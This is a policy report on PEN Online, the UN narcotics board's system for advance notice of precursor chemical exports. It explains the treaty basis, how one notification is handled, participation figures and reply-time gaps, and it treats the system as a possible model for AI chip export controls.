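# PEN Online: Advance Notice of Drug Precursor Shipments and Its Use as a Model for AI Chips

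## Precursor chemicals and the origin of advance notice

PEN Online (Pre-Export Notification Online) is a web-based system for governments to tell each other about planned exports of chemicals that illicit drug makers could use. The exporting government describes a shipment before it leaves, and the importing government can check the buyer and object. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the Vienna body that monitors the UN drug treaties, runs the system. Governments send 30,000 to 35,000 notifications through it each year, according to the INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a slide presentation for the chemical industry. The design may also be relevant to exports of AI chips, the advanced processors that train and run AI models, because there too an exporting government knows its own sellers far better than it knows the foreign buyers.

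### Chemicals with lawful and unlawful buyers

A precursor is a chemical that can be used to make an illegal drug. Many precursors are ordinary industrial or pharmaceutical goods. Others, which the INCB calls designer precursors, are close chemical relatives of controlled substances. They are made to evade the controls and usually have no recognised lawful use.

Acetic anhydride is a common industrial liquid that manufacturers use to make aspirin and cellulose acetate, the material of cigarette filters. Heroin producers also use it. Between 2001 and 2005, the authorities of 22 exporting countries and territories gave notice of shipments totalling more than 1.35 million tons, according to the INCB's *Precursors and chemicals frequently used in the illicit manufacture of narcotic drugs* (2006). Reported seizures over the same years came to 615 tons, less than 0.05 per cent of that amount. Seizures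 capture only part of what traffickers obtain, but even twenty times the seized amount would be less than one per cent of the notified trade.

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in cold and flu medicines and also a precursor of methamphetamine. Governments have both tightened and loosened controls on its sale. Oklahoma banned over-the-counter sale of the tablets in the mid-2000s, and other US states then began to monitor sales. New Zealand loosened its rules in April 2024. Customers there can now buy the medicines without a prescription after consulting a pharmacist, who records their name and address. The border restrictions did not change. This account comes from the INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025), its annual precursors report for 2024.

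A general ban on such chemicals would therefore fall almost entirely on legitimate buyers. This problem does not arise where there is no lawful demand. The INCB noted in 2006 that Afghanistan had no lawful need for acetic anhydride, so any consignment found there had to be contraband. Designer precursors with no lawful uses are just as easy to judge. But when nearly everyone buys a good honestly, officials have to judge each buyer and shipment individually.

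### How goods leave lawful trade

Diversion is the movement of goods from lawful trade into unlawful use. Unlike the secret manufacture of a chemical, it begins with a legitimate producer and often with paperwork that looks correct.

Suppose a company abroad orders half a ton of pseudoephedrine from a European manufacturer. The manufacturer sees an order, a payment and perhaps an import permit. If the company exists only on paper, or the order uses a real pharmaceutical firm's name without its knowledge, the goods leave the factory lawfully and disappear once somebody collects them. A forged import permit exploits the same weakness. Officials in the exporting country can inspect the exporter's licence and books, but they do not have the importing country's company register or its file of issued permits. Officials in the importing country have both, but they do not know a shipment is coming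 unless someone tells them. Advance notice gives them the shipment's details, so they can recognise a false name or permit.

The stated destination may be misleading. In its report for 2024, the INCB described a case in which France had given notice of 500 kilograms each of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine, a closely related chemical, bound for Libya. After meetings with the countries concerned, the Board came to believe that the goods had been diverted inside the European Union.

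Some precursors are diverted without an international sale. The same report mentions the theft of a tank container of acetic anhydride in the Netherlands. It also traces most of the potassium permanganate seized by police to sources within the country of seizure; cocaine producers use this chemical. Export notices between governments do little against such diversion.

### The 1988 Convention and the bodies that apply it

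Three UN treaties make up international drug control. The 1961 and 1971 conventions deal with drugs themselves. According to the INCB's annual report for 2025 (INCB, 2026), the third treaty, the UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances of 1988 (the 1988 Convention), introduced new rules against money-laundering and the diversion of precursors. It also gave the INCB new duties over the chemical trade. Article 12 contains the precursor rules, including an importing government's right to ask for notice before a shipment leaves.

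By November 2024, 191 states and the European Union were parties to the convention, and the INCB counted six states that were not: Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands, Somalia and Tuvalu. All the major manufacturing, exporting and importing countries had been parties since Switzerland joined in 2005.

The convention has two lists of chemicals, Table I and Table II, with stricter duties for Table I. Acetic anhydride and pseudoephedrine are in Table I, while Table II includes common solvents and acids such as acetone and sulphuric acid. The two tables held 23 chemicals in 2005 and 51 after 3 December 2024, when 18 additions took effect. Two of the 18 were precursors of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The other 16 were designer precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants, and these precursors had no regular trade and no known lawful use.

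To add a chemical, the INCB makes a recommendation and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of member states, votes on it. The Secretary-General then informs governments, and the decision takes effect 180 days later. Control of the 18 chemicals began more than eight months after the vote in March 2024. New drugs, unlike precursor chemicals, go into the schedules of the older treaties. The Commission added three in March 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) notice *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026).

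The INCB, which dates from 1968 and was created by the 1961 convention, calls itself an independent and quasi-judicial body. The UN Economic and Social Council elects its 13 members for five years, three from World Health Organization nominees and ten from government nominees, and they serve in a personal capacity. Mishra (2026) explains in *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal* that the Board's secretariat has ties to UNODC. The Board gathers and compares information, raises queries and makes recommendations, but only governments decide whether a shipment goes ahead.

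Each state acts through a competent national authority, the office it names to send, read and answer notifications. Australia's is the Office of Drug Control, whose *Apply for a pre-export notification (PEN) for a precursor substance* sets out the procedure. An exporter emails a completed form and supporting documents, and the government then notifies its counterpart in the importing country. In 2024 the INCB listed 13 countries that had not told it which authority was responsible for article 12. Some others had three or more authorities, often with overlapping duties. The INCB believes traffickers can exploit both situations.

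### From fax to an online system

Governments sent each other advance notice of precursor shipments before PEN Online existed. The INCB's precursors report for 1996 already listed the governments that had asked for notices. Authorities sent the notices by fax, and joint operations that began in 1999 relied on such exchanges. By November 2005, 70 governments had formally asked to receive notices. Most of the main exporting countries sent them for Table I chemicals whether or not the importing country had asked.

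Importing countries' replies were the weaker part of the exchange. An exporting authority needs a reply while it can still hold the goods, and the INCB cited making it easier for importing countries to respond as a particular reason for building an internet system. It developed the system with UNODC's support and offered it free to every competent national authority.

Sources disagree about when PEN Online began. UNODC gives 2005, while the INCB's recent reports give March 2006. In its report for 2005, released on 1 March 2006, the INCB wrote that the system "became operational in 2005", and slides on the Organization of American States website chart notifications from that year onwards. The two dates are compatible if authorities were already using the system in 2005 and the INCB dates its formal launch to the following March. The INCB counts notifications from March 2006, and its total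 had reached about 500,000 by July 2025.

PEN Online covers the chemicals in the two tables. Traffickers can switch to non-scheduled chemicals, those in neither table, which the INCB now describes as a major source of supply for illegal drug manufacture. In October 2022 the INCB opened a companion system, PEN Online Light, for notifications of these chemicals. Governments take part voluntarily because article 12 does not require them to give notice of chemicals outside the tables.

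### Notifications, licences and seizures

An export licence, or permit, comes before the goods leave, as a notification does, but it is permission that a government gives to its own exporter. On 22 September 2026, for example, Chinese regulators raised the number of chemicals that need a permit for export to the United States, Mexico or Canada from 16 to 18, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). A list of 41 chemicals applies to exports to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exports of the listed chemicals to other destinations need no such permit.

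A Chinese official can refuse a permit without consulting anyone in Mexico. If the official grants the permit, the Mexican authorities will not know unless someone also sends them a notification. The notification does not itself authorise the shipment.

An import permit is permission from the importing government to a buyer in its own country. Some countries require permits for both imports and exports. Indonesia, for instance, adopted a rule in the mid-2000s requiring individual import and export authorisations for all 23 chemicals then in the tables. For drugs themselves, the INCB runs a separate electronic system, I2ES, for exchanging import and export authorisations between governments. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) lists a lower risk of fraud as an advantage of electronic authorisations over paper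 ones. The World Trade Organization's overview of the drug treaties also treats notification and authorisation as separate systems.

Governments can combine export controls with advance notice. In May 2024 China added 24 chemicals that are not in the international tables to a list for which exporters need a letter of non-objection before shipping to certain countries. It also had the chemicals added to PEN Online Light so that importing governments could receive notice of the shipments.

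After receiving a notification, an importing government can send an objection, a reply that the shipment should not go ahead. The reason may be a suspected front company or just a missing document. If the exporting side then permanently withholds the goods, the INCB calls this a stopped shipment, whether the problem was administrative or a suspected diversion. A seizure, by contrast, requires an order from a court or other competent authority, under which the state takes custody of the goods or prohibits anyone from moving them. The number of stopped shipments therefore doesn't measure crime, and adding it to the number of seizures would mix paperwork failures with law enforcement actions.

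### Where the evidence comes from

PEN Online provides totals of notifications sent, read and objected to. Governments also fill in an annual questionnaire, form D, on seizures, the use of non-scheduled chemicals and methods of diversion. The Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS) lets authorities share information about individual seizures and suspicious shipments as they happen. Other evidence comes from accounts of single cases, results of joint operations and a smaller body of outside research.

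Most of this material comes through the INCB, which runs PEN Online, urges governments to use it and also assesses how well it works. The INCB is therefore judging its own system when it calls PEN Online "the most effective tool used by Governments" for following the precursor trade in real time. News coverage adds less independent support than it seems to. In February 2026, for example, Mishra, writing for UN News, and the UN Information Service both described how authorities had used PEN Online to keep three tons of a fentanyl precursor from traffickers, but both took the case from the INCB's annual report.

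Outsiders have few ways to check the data on precursor trade and diversion. Only competent national authorities can access PEN Online, and the Board keeps figures on lawful trade confidential when a government asks. The questionnaire data also have large gaps. Only 81 of the 191 states parties had returned form D for 2023 by the deadline of 30 June 2024. By November, 115 governments had returned it, but only 33 gave any information on methods of diversion. The Board itself cautions that seizure figures vary with the effort that police and customs put in.

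To its credit, the INCB publishes these shortcomings and names the governments that fail to report. Its notification totals are simple counts of messages on a platform it operates. Claims about prevented diversion need more care, because they depend on a judgement about where a shipment would have gone if nobody had stopped it.

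## The treaty rule and the path of one notification

### A duty that begins with a request

The 1988 Convention requires advance notice only if the importing country has requested it. Article 12, paragraph 10(a), lets a government make this request to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, 1988). Every party that exports a Table I chemical to that country must then supply certain details before the goods leave.

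The request is a short letter. In the model letter on the Organization of American States (OAS) website, *Notification under Article 12, Paragraph 10(a)*, the government lists the chemicals and names the office that should receive the notices. It sends the letter through its permanent mission to the UN and asks the Secretary-General to pass it on to all states, including those outside the convention. By November 2024, 122 governments had made a formal request, according to the INCB.

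The drafters first considered a stronger rule that would have required notice of every Table I export, even without a request, according to the official United Nations commentary of 1998. The opponents notably included the member states of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. Critics pointed to the large lawful trade in chemicals such as ephedrine, which drug companies use in medicines, and saw no reason to report shipments that nobody suspected. One suggestion was to require notice of suspicious exports only, but paragraph 9 of the same article already did that. The conference agreed to require full information for any country that asked. A country with an understaffed drug control office may need the notices most, but the rule doesn't entitle it to any until that office files a request.

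Paragraph 10(a) covers Table I only. Governments also ask for notice of Table II chemicals such as acetone, but the legal basis for those requests is weaker. The United Nations commentary bases them on article 24, which lets a party adopt stricter measures than the convention requires. When a government asks for Table II notices, the Secretary-General informs all other governments that these are required too. But article 24 places no express duty on other states, and the commentary calls the arrangement an "informal extension". In practice the INCB does not distinguish between the two tables. It reminds exporting governments that they must notify any country that has officially asked, and its request forms cover both tables. An exporting state that ignored a Table II request would be breaking with established practice, but a treaty violation would be harder to prove than for Table I.

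Paragraph 10(b) also allows a state to apply stricter rules, for instance by sending notices that nobody has requested, as the EU does. EUR-Lex's *Council Regulation (EC) No 111/2005* (2025), the consolidated text of the EU rules on precursor trade with outside countries, requires notice of every export in Category 1, the most strictly controlled group. For those chemicals, the EU has adopted much the same rule that its member states opposed at the conference.

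### What the notice contains

The exporting government must supply the following details:

- the name and address of the exporter and the importer and, when available, of the consignee (the party that takes delivery);
- the name of the chemical;
- the quantity;
- the expected point of entry and date of dispatch;
- any other information on which the two governments have agreed.

A notice can meet these requirements without naming the final user, the method of payment or the countries the goods will pass through. It also goes only to the importing country, although goods can disappear from a port on the way.

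Paragraph 9 deals with some of this, but only for suspicious shipments. It applies to both tables and binds every party without a request. Governments must monitor the trade together with the companies involved, which must report suspicious orders. A government that has reason to believe a shipment is bound for illegal drug manufacture must warn the other countries concerned as soon as possible, including transit countries, according to the United Nations commentary. The warning must give the grounds for the suspicion, such as details of the payment. Parties must also require accurate labels and shipping documents, have companies keep the documents for at least two years, and provide for seizure where the evidence is sufficient.

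A warning under paragraph 9 depends on somebody already being suspicious, while a notice under paragraph 10 also covers orders that look ordinary.

Paragraph 14 exempts pharmaceutical preparations and other mixtures from which the chemical is hard to recover. Cold tablets containing pseudoephedrine can therefore fall outside the treaty duty, although traffickers also buy them. The INCB recommends that governments control such preparations the same way as the chemicals themselves. The EU requires notice for certain medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which it classes as Category 4.

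A notice also reveals commercial information, since it shows who is buying how much from whom. Under paragraph 11, the sending government may require the recipient to keep trade secrets confidential. The conference rejected a proposal that would have let governments withhold such information. Under the EU regulation, EU authorities must demand confidentiality from the foreign authority.

### One shipment, from application to release

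Suppose the seller in the earlier order for half a ton of pseudoephedrine is in Ireland, and the buyer, a tablet maker, is in a country outside the EU that has asked for notices.

**The company applies.** Ireland's medicines regulator, the Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA), sets out the requirements in *Licensing and registration of operators*. For a Category 1 chemical such as pseudoephedrine, the company needs a licence to trade and an export authorisation for the shipment, and the regulator must send a notification. The application for the authorisation names the exporter, the importer, any other company involved in the shipment and the ultimate consignee. It also gives the quantity, the transport arrangements and, if the company already knows it, the route. This is more than the treaty requires, but the application does not have to name the end user, who may be different from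 the ultimate consignee under the EU definition.

**The exporting authority checks the file.** The authority must refuse the authorisation if details are missing or if it has reasonable grounds to think they are false, and it can do so without contacting anyone abroad. If the file looks sound, the authority enters the shipment in PEN Online, where the competent national authority in the buyer's country can open the notice.

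**The importing authority checks the buyer.** Officials can expose a front company by checking the company register or visiting the address, and they can call a real manufacturer to find out whether someone else has used its name. According to the United Nations commentary, traffickers have also used one import permit several times, which officials can detect by comparing the permit with the quantities already arrived.

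A genuine manufacturer working with traffickers is harder to catch. It may order more of the controlled chemical than it needs and sell the surplus, or it may make its products with an uncontrolled substitute and pass the controlled chemical on while its records show lawful use. Checking the notice will not uncover the second scheme, because the buyer is real and the quantity fits its production.

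**The importing authority replies.** It can accept the shipment, ask for more information or object. Paragraph 10 does not require a reply or set a deadline for one, but the commentary treats feedback to the exporting government as implicit in the general idea of cooperation.

**The exporting authority releases or holds the goods.** If the reply is favourable, or if the waiting period ends without one, the Irish regulator can issue the authorisation. The company presents it to customs, and the document travels with the goods. The goods must leave before the authorisation expires, normally within six months, and the regulator can suspend or revoke it if suspicions arise. If the buyer's government objects, the regulator can hold the shipment while the two authorities investigate. The company may be able to supply a missing document and ship later. If the buyer turns out to be a front company,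 the regulator refuses the authorisation and the shipment is stopped.

### What the INCB secretariat sees and can do

Paragraph 10 provides for an exchange between two governments and gives the INCB no part in it. The secretariat sees the notifications because it runs the platform. In a slide presentation, the INCB secretariat (2012) wrote that its experts assessed every notification for signs of diversion and that it launched investigations into suspicious orders. Governments were then sending about 2,000 notifications a month. At the present rate of 30,000 to 35,000 a year, the secretariat would have to assess 120 to 140 every working day. Unless software does much of the assessment, most notifications can receive only a brief look.

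Unlike national authorities, the secretariat can compare notices from all over the world. An exporting authority knows about its own country's shipments, and an importing authority knows about those bound for its territory, so neither would necessarily notice the same buyer placing orders in several regions at once. The secretariat can raise such a pattern with the governments concerned and help them verify the buyer. In the Libyan case, for example, the INCB identified the French shipment as suspicious.

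The Board cannot hold goods itself, but article 22 lets it respond when a government neglects its duties under article 12. The Board can request information, call for remedial measures and, if the government does not act, report the matter to the other parties and UN bodies. These decisions need a two-thirds majority of the Board, and its exchanges with the government remain confidential until the last stage. The procedure may put pressure on a government over time, but it is much too slow to stop a container due to sail next week.

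### Checking the quantity

A genuine buyer can still order a suspicious amount. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs has asked governments to estimate their annual legitimate requirements, the amount that lawful users need to import in a year, for four precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The INCB publishes the estimates, so an exporting authority can check the figure for the buyer's country before it approves a shipment. The request does not cover acetic anhydride.

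The INCB secretariat's guidance divides the estimate into medical, research and industrial needs, lawful exports and reserve stocks. Governments can work out medical needs from hospital use, pharmacy sales and insurance claims, and take account of local prescribing habits.

Suppose the country in the example needs 1,600 kilograms of pseudoephedrine for medicines at home, 300 kilograms for products it exports and 100 kilograms for reserves. Its estimated annual legitimate requirement is then 2,000 kilograms. By September, two other exporting countries have notified shipments totalling 1,700 kilograms. The Irish order of 500 kilograms would bring the year's total to 2,200 kilograms, 10 per cent above the estimate.

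If the Irish regulator knows only about its own shipment, it sees 500 kilograms against a requirement of 2,000 and has no reason for concern. The importing authority and the secretariat can add up all the notices and see the excess. The excess does not prove diversion, since demand may have risen or an earlier shipment may never have left. In 2024 several countries received notices that brought them close to or above their estimates, and the INCB asked the authorities to explain.

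The check depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the same country had reported a requirement of 10,000 kilograms, the 2,200 kilograms would be 22 per cent of it and attract no attention. The INCB found several countries whose estimates were far higher than the amounts imported or notified. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate, but more than 45 countries and territories had failed to keep theirs up to date, and some figures were over ten years old. Even an accurate national estimate does not show whether a particular buyer is honest. A front company can place a modest order early in the year, when the country's imports are still well below the estimate.

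Traffickers may also try to raise the estimate by having companies report large needs. The INCB secretariat has told governments to treat sudden jumps as a warning sign, to audit the companies behind them and to consider removing diverted quantities from the next estimate, since the country's lawful users evidently did not need them.

### Waiting periods and the effect of silence

Since the convention sets no deadline for a reply, each exporting country decides how long the goods must wait and what happens if nobody answers.

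The EU gives the importing country 15 working days to reply to a notice. If the importing country has not advised by then that the goods might be meant for illegal drug manufacture, the exporting member state may authorise the shipment but does not have to. Under the same EUR-Lex text, the member state's authority must normally decide on an application within 15 working days of considering the file complete, so it has to send the notice at once to give the importing country the full reply period before the decision is due. Authorities may use a simplified notification procedure where they are satisfied that it creates no risk of diversion.

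These rules may change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed merging this regulation with the one for trade inside the EU (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The proposal would also ban trade in designer precursors, with exceptions for research and for any lawful uses that emerge.

Australia allows much less time. Under the Office of Drug Control's *Pre-export notification (PEN) for a precursor substance*, an exporter must submit its form at least five business days before shipment. After that, it can ship without a reply from abroad unless officials tell it that the shipment cannot proceed. The goods must leave within three months, and the quantity may not exceed the amount on the form.

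The Australian period starts when the company submits the form to its own government. If officials take two days to process it and notify the importing country, that country's authority has three business days left to investigate. For a notice on Monday 2 November 2026, ignoring public holidays, the Australian period would end on 9 November and the EU period on 23 November. An authority that needs two weeks to inspect a buyer's premises could answer the EU notice in time but not the Australian one.

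Australia also exempts consignments of acetone, toluene and five other chemicals from the duty to notify if they are under 100 litres. This spares laboratories and small traders some paperwork, but the United Nations commentary warns that traffickers can stay below such thresholds by buying from several suppliers. Australia bans all exports of acetic anhydride to Afghanistan.

Section 971 of title 21 of the US Code generally requires a US exporter to notify the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) at least 15 days before the transaction. The export can then go ahead unless the government suspends it because the chemical may be diverted. The DEA's *Revision of Import and Export Requirements for Controlled Substances* (2016) moved the procedure online. Once the exporter has filed a complete declaration, the DEA issues a notice of receipt, which the exporter must include in its customs filing.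 The DEA also sends the declaration to customs electronically, so officers can compare it with the filing. These checks guard against an exporter that skips the notice or alters the details, but they do not by themselves involve the buyer's government.

China requires a letter of non-objection for certain destinations, but a guarantee from the importer can meet this requirement. Under Ministry of Commerce rules, the exporter must submit either an original certificate of lawful use from the importing government or a guarantee of lawful use from the importer. One application can cover up to twelve batches. The ministry's general rules for precursor trade, which Beijing Review (2006) printed in English, also accept a guarantee from either the government or the importer.

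The effect of a foreign government's silence depends on which document the exporter uses. If the exporter relies on a government certificate, silence blocks the sale because there is no certificate to submit. In the EU and Australia, by contrast, the goods can leave if nobody answers. If the exporter relies on the importer's guarantee, the foreign government may not have looked at the order at all, and a front company can easily sign a guarantee. China Daily's *Control of precursor chemical exports tightened* reports that the public security and commerce departments review the documents. The rules also subject these exports to an "international inspection system", which appears to mean a check with the destination country. The protection a guarantee offers depends on how thorough those checks are.

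### Whether an objection binds the exporter

Paragraph 10 requires the exporting state to inform the importing state, but not to wait for an answer or follow one, so an objection does not in itself prohibit the shipment. However, a government that released goods after learning that the buyer was fictitious would find it hard to reconcile this with its general duty under article 12 to prevent diversion. The United Nations commentary notes that an exporting country's responsibility may go beyond passing on information.

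An objection binds the company once the exporting government acts on it under national law. In the EU, the outcome depends on the reason for the objection. Member states must refuse an authorisation if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods are intended for illegal drug manufacture, and a foreign authority's warning will often provide those grounds. Under the EUR-Lex text, a missing import permit is a specific ground for refusal only where the EU has an agreement with the importing country that requires such a permit. In other cases the authority may still hold the shipment, since it has little reason to release goods that foreign customs officers are likely to turn away.

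In Australia, a company must not export a shipment once the responsible official has told it that the shipment cannot proceed. A foreign objection therefore binds the exporter after an Australian official has adopted it. In each of these systems, the exporting country's government decides whether the shipment can proceed.

The importing country can still refuse entry or, with sufficient evidence, seize the goods on arrival. But if the exporting government releases a shipment that traffickers plan to divert along the way, authorities at the stated destination may never get to inspect it.

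## Participation, reading and reply times in the official records

Goods can leave the EU or Australia even if the importing country never answers the notice. Advance notice therefore protects that country only if its authorities open the notice, check the buyer and reply before the shipping date. In its precursors report for 2024, the INCB counted the governments that had asked for notices, those with access to PEN Online and those that used it regularly. It has also published the share of notices that importing authorities open. There appears to be no published measure of how quickly they reply.

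### Requests, access and regular use

By 1 November 2024, 122 governments had formally asked for notices, 169 countries and territories had access to PEN Online, and 145 of those used it regularly. In the year before that date, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices through the system.

A government can register for PEN Online without making the treaty request, and at least 47 of the 169 had done so. Officials in those governments can read any notices they receive, but article 12 does not oblige exporting governments to notify them. Some exporters, including the EU for its most strictly controlled chemicals, send notices to everyone. The INCB lists 197 states as parties or non-parties to the convention, so at least 28 had no access to PEN Online, and more if some of the 169 are territories. The number with access had not changed since the previous year's report.

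The 122 requests differ in scope. Some governments want notice of shipments of every chemical in both tables, while others have asked for notice only for Table I or selected chemicals. A government that named its chemicals years ago may have to send a new request to cover chemicals added to the tables since then.

Morocco, Somalia and Viet Nam all made requests in 2024 for every chemical in both tables. Somalia is not a party to the 1988 Convention, and article 12 gives parties the right to request notices, so exporting governments may have no strict legal duty to honour its request. The INCB still includes the request in the total. Somalia has asked the INCB how it can join the convention. The other five states outside the convention had made no request.

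It is very unlikely that all 145 regular users work with PEN Online "nearly daily", although the INCB describes them that way in one passage. If the year's notices had been spread evenly, each user would have received about 237, or roughly one every working day. Trade in chemicals is much more concentrated than that, so many small importers must receive far fewer. At least 80 of the regular users sent no notices during the year, so most of them took part only as importers, reading and answering other countries' messages.

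### The gaps in Africa and Oceania

The INCB named 32 countries in Africa and ten in Oceania that had not asked for notices. These make up about 60% of the countries in each region and include Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Senegal in Africa, and Fiji and Papua New Guinea in Oceania.

The Board separately urged 21 countries, 13 in Africa and eight in Oceania, to register for PEN Online and use it. Twenty of them had also not requested advance notices of shipments. The exception is Tonga, which has apparently requested notices without using the system that delivers them.

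A country also needs an office to receive the notices. Of the 13 countries that had not given the INCB full information about a responsible authority, seven are in Africa, four are in Oceania, and the other two are San Marino and the State of Palestine. Four of the 13, including Somalia and Liberia, have a competent authority but had not specified what it was responsible for.

Many of the same governments are missing from other precursor records. Of the 21 countries that the Board urged to register, 19 had not returned form D, the annual questionnaire, for 2023, and 13 had not returned it for ten years or more. Many governments also did not answer a survey on national precursor controls that the Board began in June 2021. By November 2023, it had received answers from 21 of the 27 EU member states, but from only eight of 54 African governments and one of 16 in Oceania. The problem seems to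 be a general shortage of staff or attention for precursor control, which better software would do little to fix.

The INCB praised registered users in Oceania, the Americas, Asia and Europe for actively using the system, but was concerned that some registered importing authorities in Africa did not open their notices regularly, or at all. The main task in Oceania is therefore to get more governments to register, while in Africa some registered authorities also need to start opening their notices regularly. During the year the INCB trained 20 officials from eight countries, all in Oceania or East and South-East Asia, to use PEN Online and its companion system.

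Most of the absent countries buy few chemicals, so their absence leaves only a small part of world trade unchecked. An exporting authority should also be suspicious of a large order for a small island state, even without help from abroad. But traffickers choose the destination on the paperwork, and they have good reason to pick one where nobody will check the buyer. The INCB also regards Africa and Oceania as vulnerable because of the number of states there that have not joined the convention.

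### Growth since the launch

The available figures show a large rise in participation since PEN Online began, followed by a plateau.

| Date | Governments that had asked for notices | Countries and territories with access | Notices per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | 70 | – | – |
| 2012 | – | – | about 24,000 |
| November 2023 | 119 | 169 | slightly under 34,400 |
| November 2024 | 122 | 169 | about 34,400 |
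| 2025 | – | 170 (July) | over 34,000 |

The 2012 figure assumes that the secretariat's estimate of 2,000 notices a month held for the whole year. The 2023 figure for requests is the 2024 total minus the three newcomers in 2024. The July 2025 access figure comes from the INCB's slides for the chemical industry, and the number of notices for 2025 comes from Mishra.

Exporting countries sent about 500,000 notices between March 2006 and July 2025, or roughly 26,000 a year on average, so the present rate must be higher than in the early years. The increase could come from more trade, more requests from importing countries or better compliance by exporters, and the totals do not separate these causes. The additions to the tables probably contributed little, since many of them are designer precursors. More notices do not necessarily mean that a larger share of shipments is now covered. Measuring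 coverage would require comparing the notices with customs records of actual exports.

### Two totals that do not match

Public accounts of PEN Online differ on how many countries take part. According to Mishra, more than 190 countries and territories cooperated through the platform in 2025, while the INCB counted registered users in 170 in July of that year. Another 20 are unlikely to have registered in the following months, because the number had risen by only one since November 2024.

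The higher figure may include every destination named in a notice, even those where nobody can log in. It could also combine PEN Online with PEN Online Light. The UN Information Service's press release on the same annual report has a similar number, but its "nearly 200" refers to governments, territories and international partners that use the tools of GRIDS, a separate INCB programme on dangerous substances outside the treaties. The better figure for access to PEN Online itself is 170.

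The number of shipments is harder to reconcile with the number of notices. The INCB told the chemical industry that PEN Online had monitored nearly 28,000 shipments in 2024, about 6,400 fewer than the number of notices sent in the year to 1 November 2024.

The difference in dates cannot explain this, because the two periods share ten months and governments send only about 5,700 notices in two average months. Even if they had sent none in November and December 2024, the calendar-year total would still have been about 28,700. Objections do not explain it either. Importing governments objected to 8 per cent of the notices, or about 2,750, and exporting governments later released most of those shipments.

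Some exporters may have cancelled or corrected a notice, and a consignment containing several chemicals may have needed more than one notice. Or the INCB may count a shipment as monitored only if the importing authority has opened the notice. At the long-run average of 85 per cent, about 29,200 of the 34,400 notices would have been opened. The slides do not define "monitored", so the gap is not evidence that 6,400 shipments disappeared. Mishra's figure of "over 34,000 planned shipments" for 2025 is probably a count of notices.

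The nearly 28,000 shipments contained 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres of controlled chemicals. Bulk solvents and acids from Table II probably account for most of the litres. A tanker of solvent and a small consignment of a fentanyl precursor each count as one notice, although a mistake with the precursor could do far more harm. The yearly number of notices therefore measures the authorities' workload but indicates little about the danger in the trade.

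### The voluntary system

PEN Online Light, the companion system for non-scheduled chemicals, is much smaller. From its opening in October 2022 to November 2024, 15 exporting governments sent almost 1,700 notices to 66 importing countries and territories, according to the INCB. Asia and the Americas received about 85 per cent of the notices. The notices most often covered the industrial solvent GBL and two other common chemicals, caustic soda and acetic acid.

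Only 42 governments, counting both exporters and importers, were using the system at that point. At least 24 of the 66 destinations were therefore not using it, and they may not have read the notices sent to them through the platform.

By July 2025 the INCB counted active users of the voluntary system in 80 countries and territories, and 2,400 notices in total. Governments send more notices than that through the main system in an average month. But the shipments covered by the voluntary system can be very large. In 2024 it covered just over 700, with a combined weight of more than 136,000 tons.

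Unlike PEN Online, the voluntary system is also open to agencies other than the competent national authorities, if they regulate chemicals or enforce the laws on them. This wider access may help it grow. But only 15 exporting governments take part, so an importing authority that receives no notices cannot assume that no shipments are coming.

### Opening a notice and checking it

According to the INCB's figures of July 2025, importing authorities had viewed 85 per cent of the 500,000 notices sent since the launch, leaving about 75,000 unopened. At the present volume, about 5,200 notices would go unopened each year if the same share were viewed. But 85 per cent is an average over 19 years, and the current share could be higher or lower.

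A worldwide percentage also gives most weight to the countries that import most. If authorities in a region that receives 3 per cent of all notices opened none of them, and everyone else opened every notice, the worldwide share opened would still be 97 per cent. A serious failure in a region with little trade can therefore barely affect the total, so the INCB's remarks about Africa matter more than the region's share of trade would suggest.

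"Viewed" means that somebody opened the notice. A notice counts towards the percentage viewed whether the official then called the buyer and inspected its premises or did nothing.

Some authorities also lack the records they need for a proper check. In the survey that began in 2021, about a quarter of the responding governments told the INCB that they had no controls on domestic trade in at least one Table I chemical, and about a fifth that they had none on the end use of at least one. Only 78 governments had replied, and those that neglect precursor control were probably less likely to answer, so the true proportions may be higher. An official in a country without these controls may be able to confirm that the buyer exists, but may have no register of the companies that handle the chemical and no declaration of its intended use.

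### The missing figure on reply times

A notice counts as viewed even if an official opens it too late. If an official logs in to PEN Online only on the first working day of each month, a notice that arrives the next morning waits about four weeks. By then the EU and Australian waiting periods have both ended, so the goods may already be at sea.

National deadlines, such as the five working days on the Australian Office of Drug Control's *Pre-export notification* page, do not show how long the authority in Jakarta or Nairobi takes to answer.

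The INCB could probably calculate reply times from its own records. Each notice contains the expected date of dispatch, and an online platform would normally log when a user opens or answers a message. The most useful figure would be the share of notices opened before the dispatch date, broken down by region. The median reply time and the share of notices that never receive a reply would also help.

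A low reply rate would not by itself prove neglect. The INCB asks importing governments to respond "in a timely manner, where necessary", which allows an authority that has found nothing wrong to stay silent. An exporting authority that hears nothing for 15 working days therefore does not know whether the importing authority has approved the buyer or never read the notice.

Egypt has removed this ambiguity for its own exports. Since 1 April 2023, according to the INCB, the Egyptian Drug Authority has suspended any precursor shipment that the importing authority does not explicitly authorise through PEN Online. If the importing authority leaves a notice unread, the buyer does not receive its goods and can complain to its own government, which gives the authority a reason to log in.

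Under Egypt's rule, if authorities left 15 per cent of its notices unopened, in line with the worldwide average, at least 15 per cent of its notified shipments would be suspended until someone answered, including those between honest companies. A similar rule elsewhere would most delay trade with the countries that read the smallest share of their notices, many of which may depend on imported medicines and chemicals. An exporting country that adopted it would need some way to reach an authority that does not respond, perhaps through an embassy or the INCB secretariat.

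### Old estimates of lawful demand

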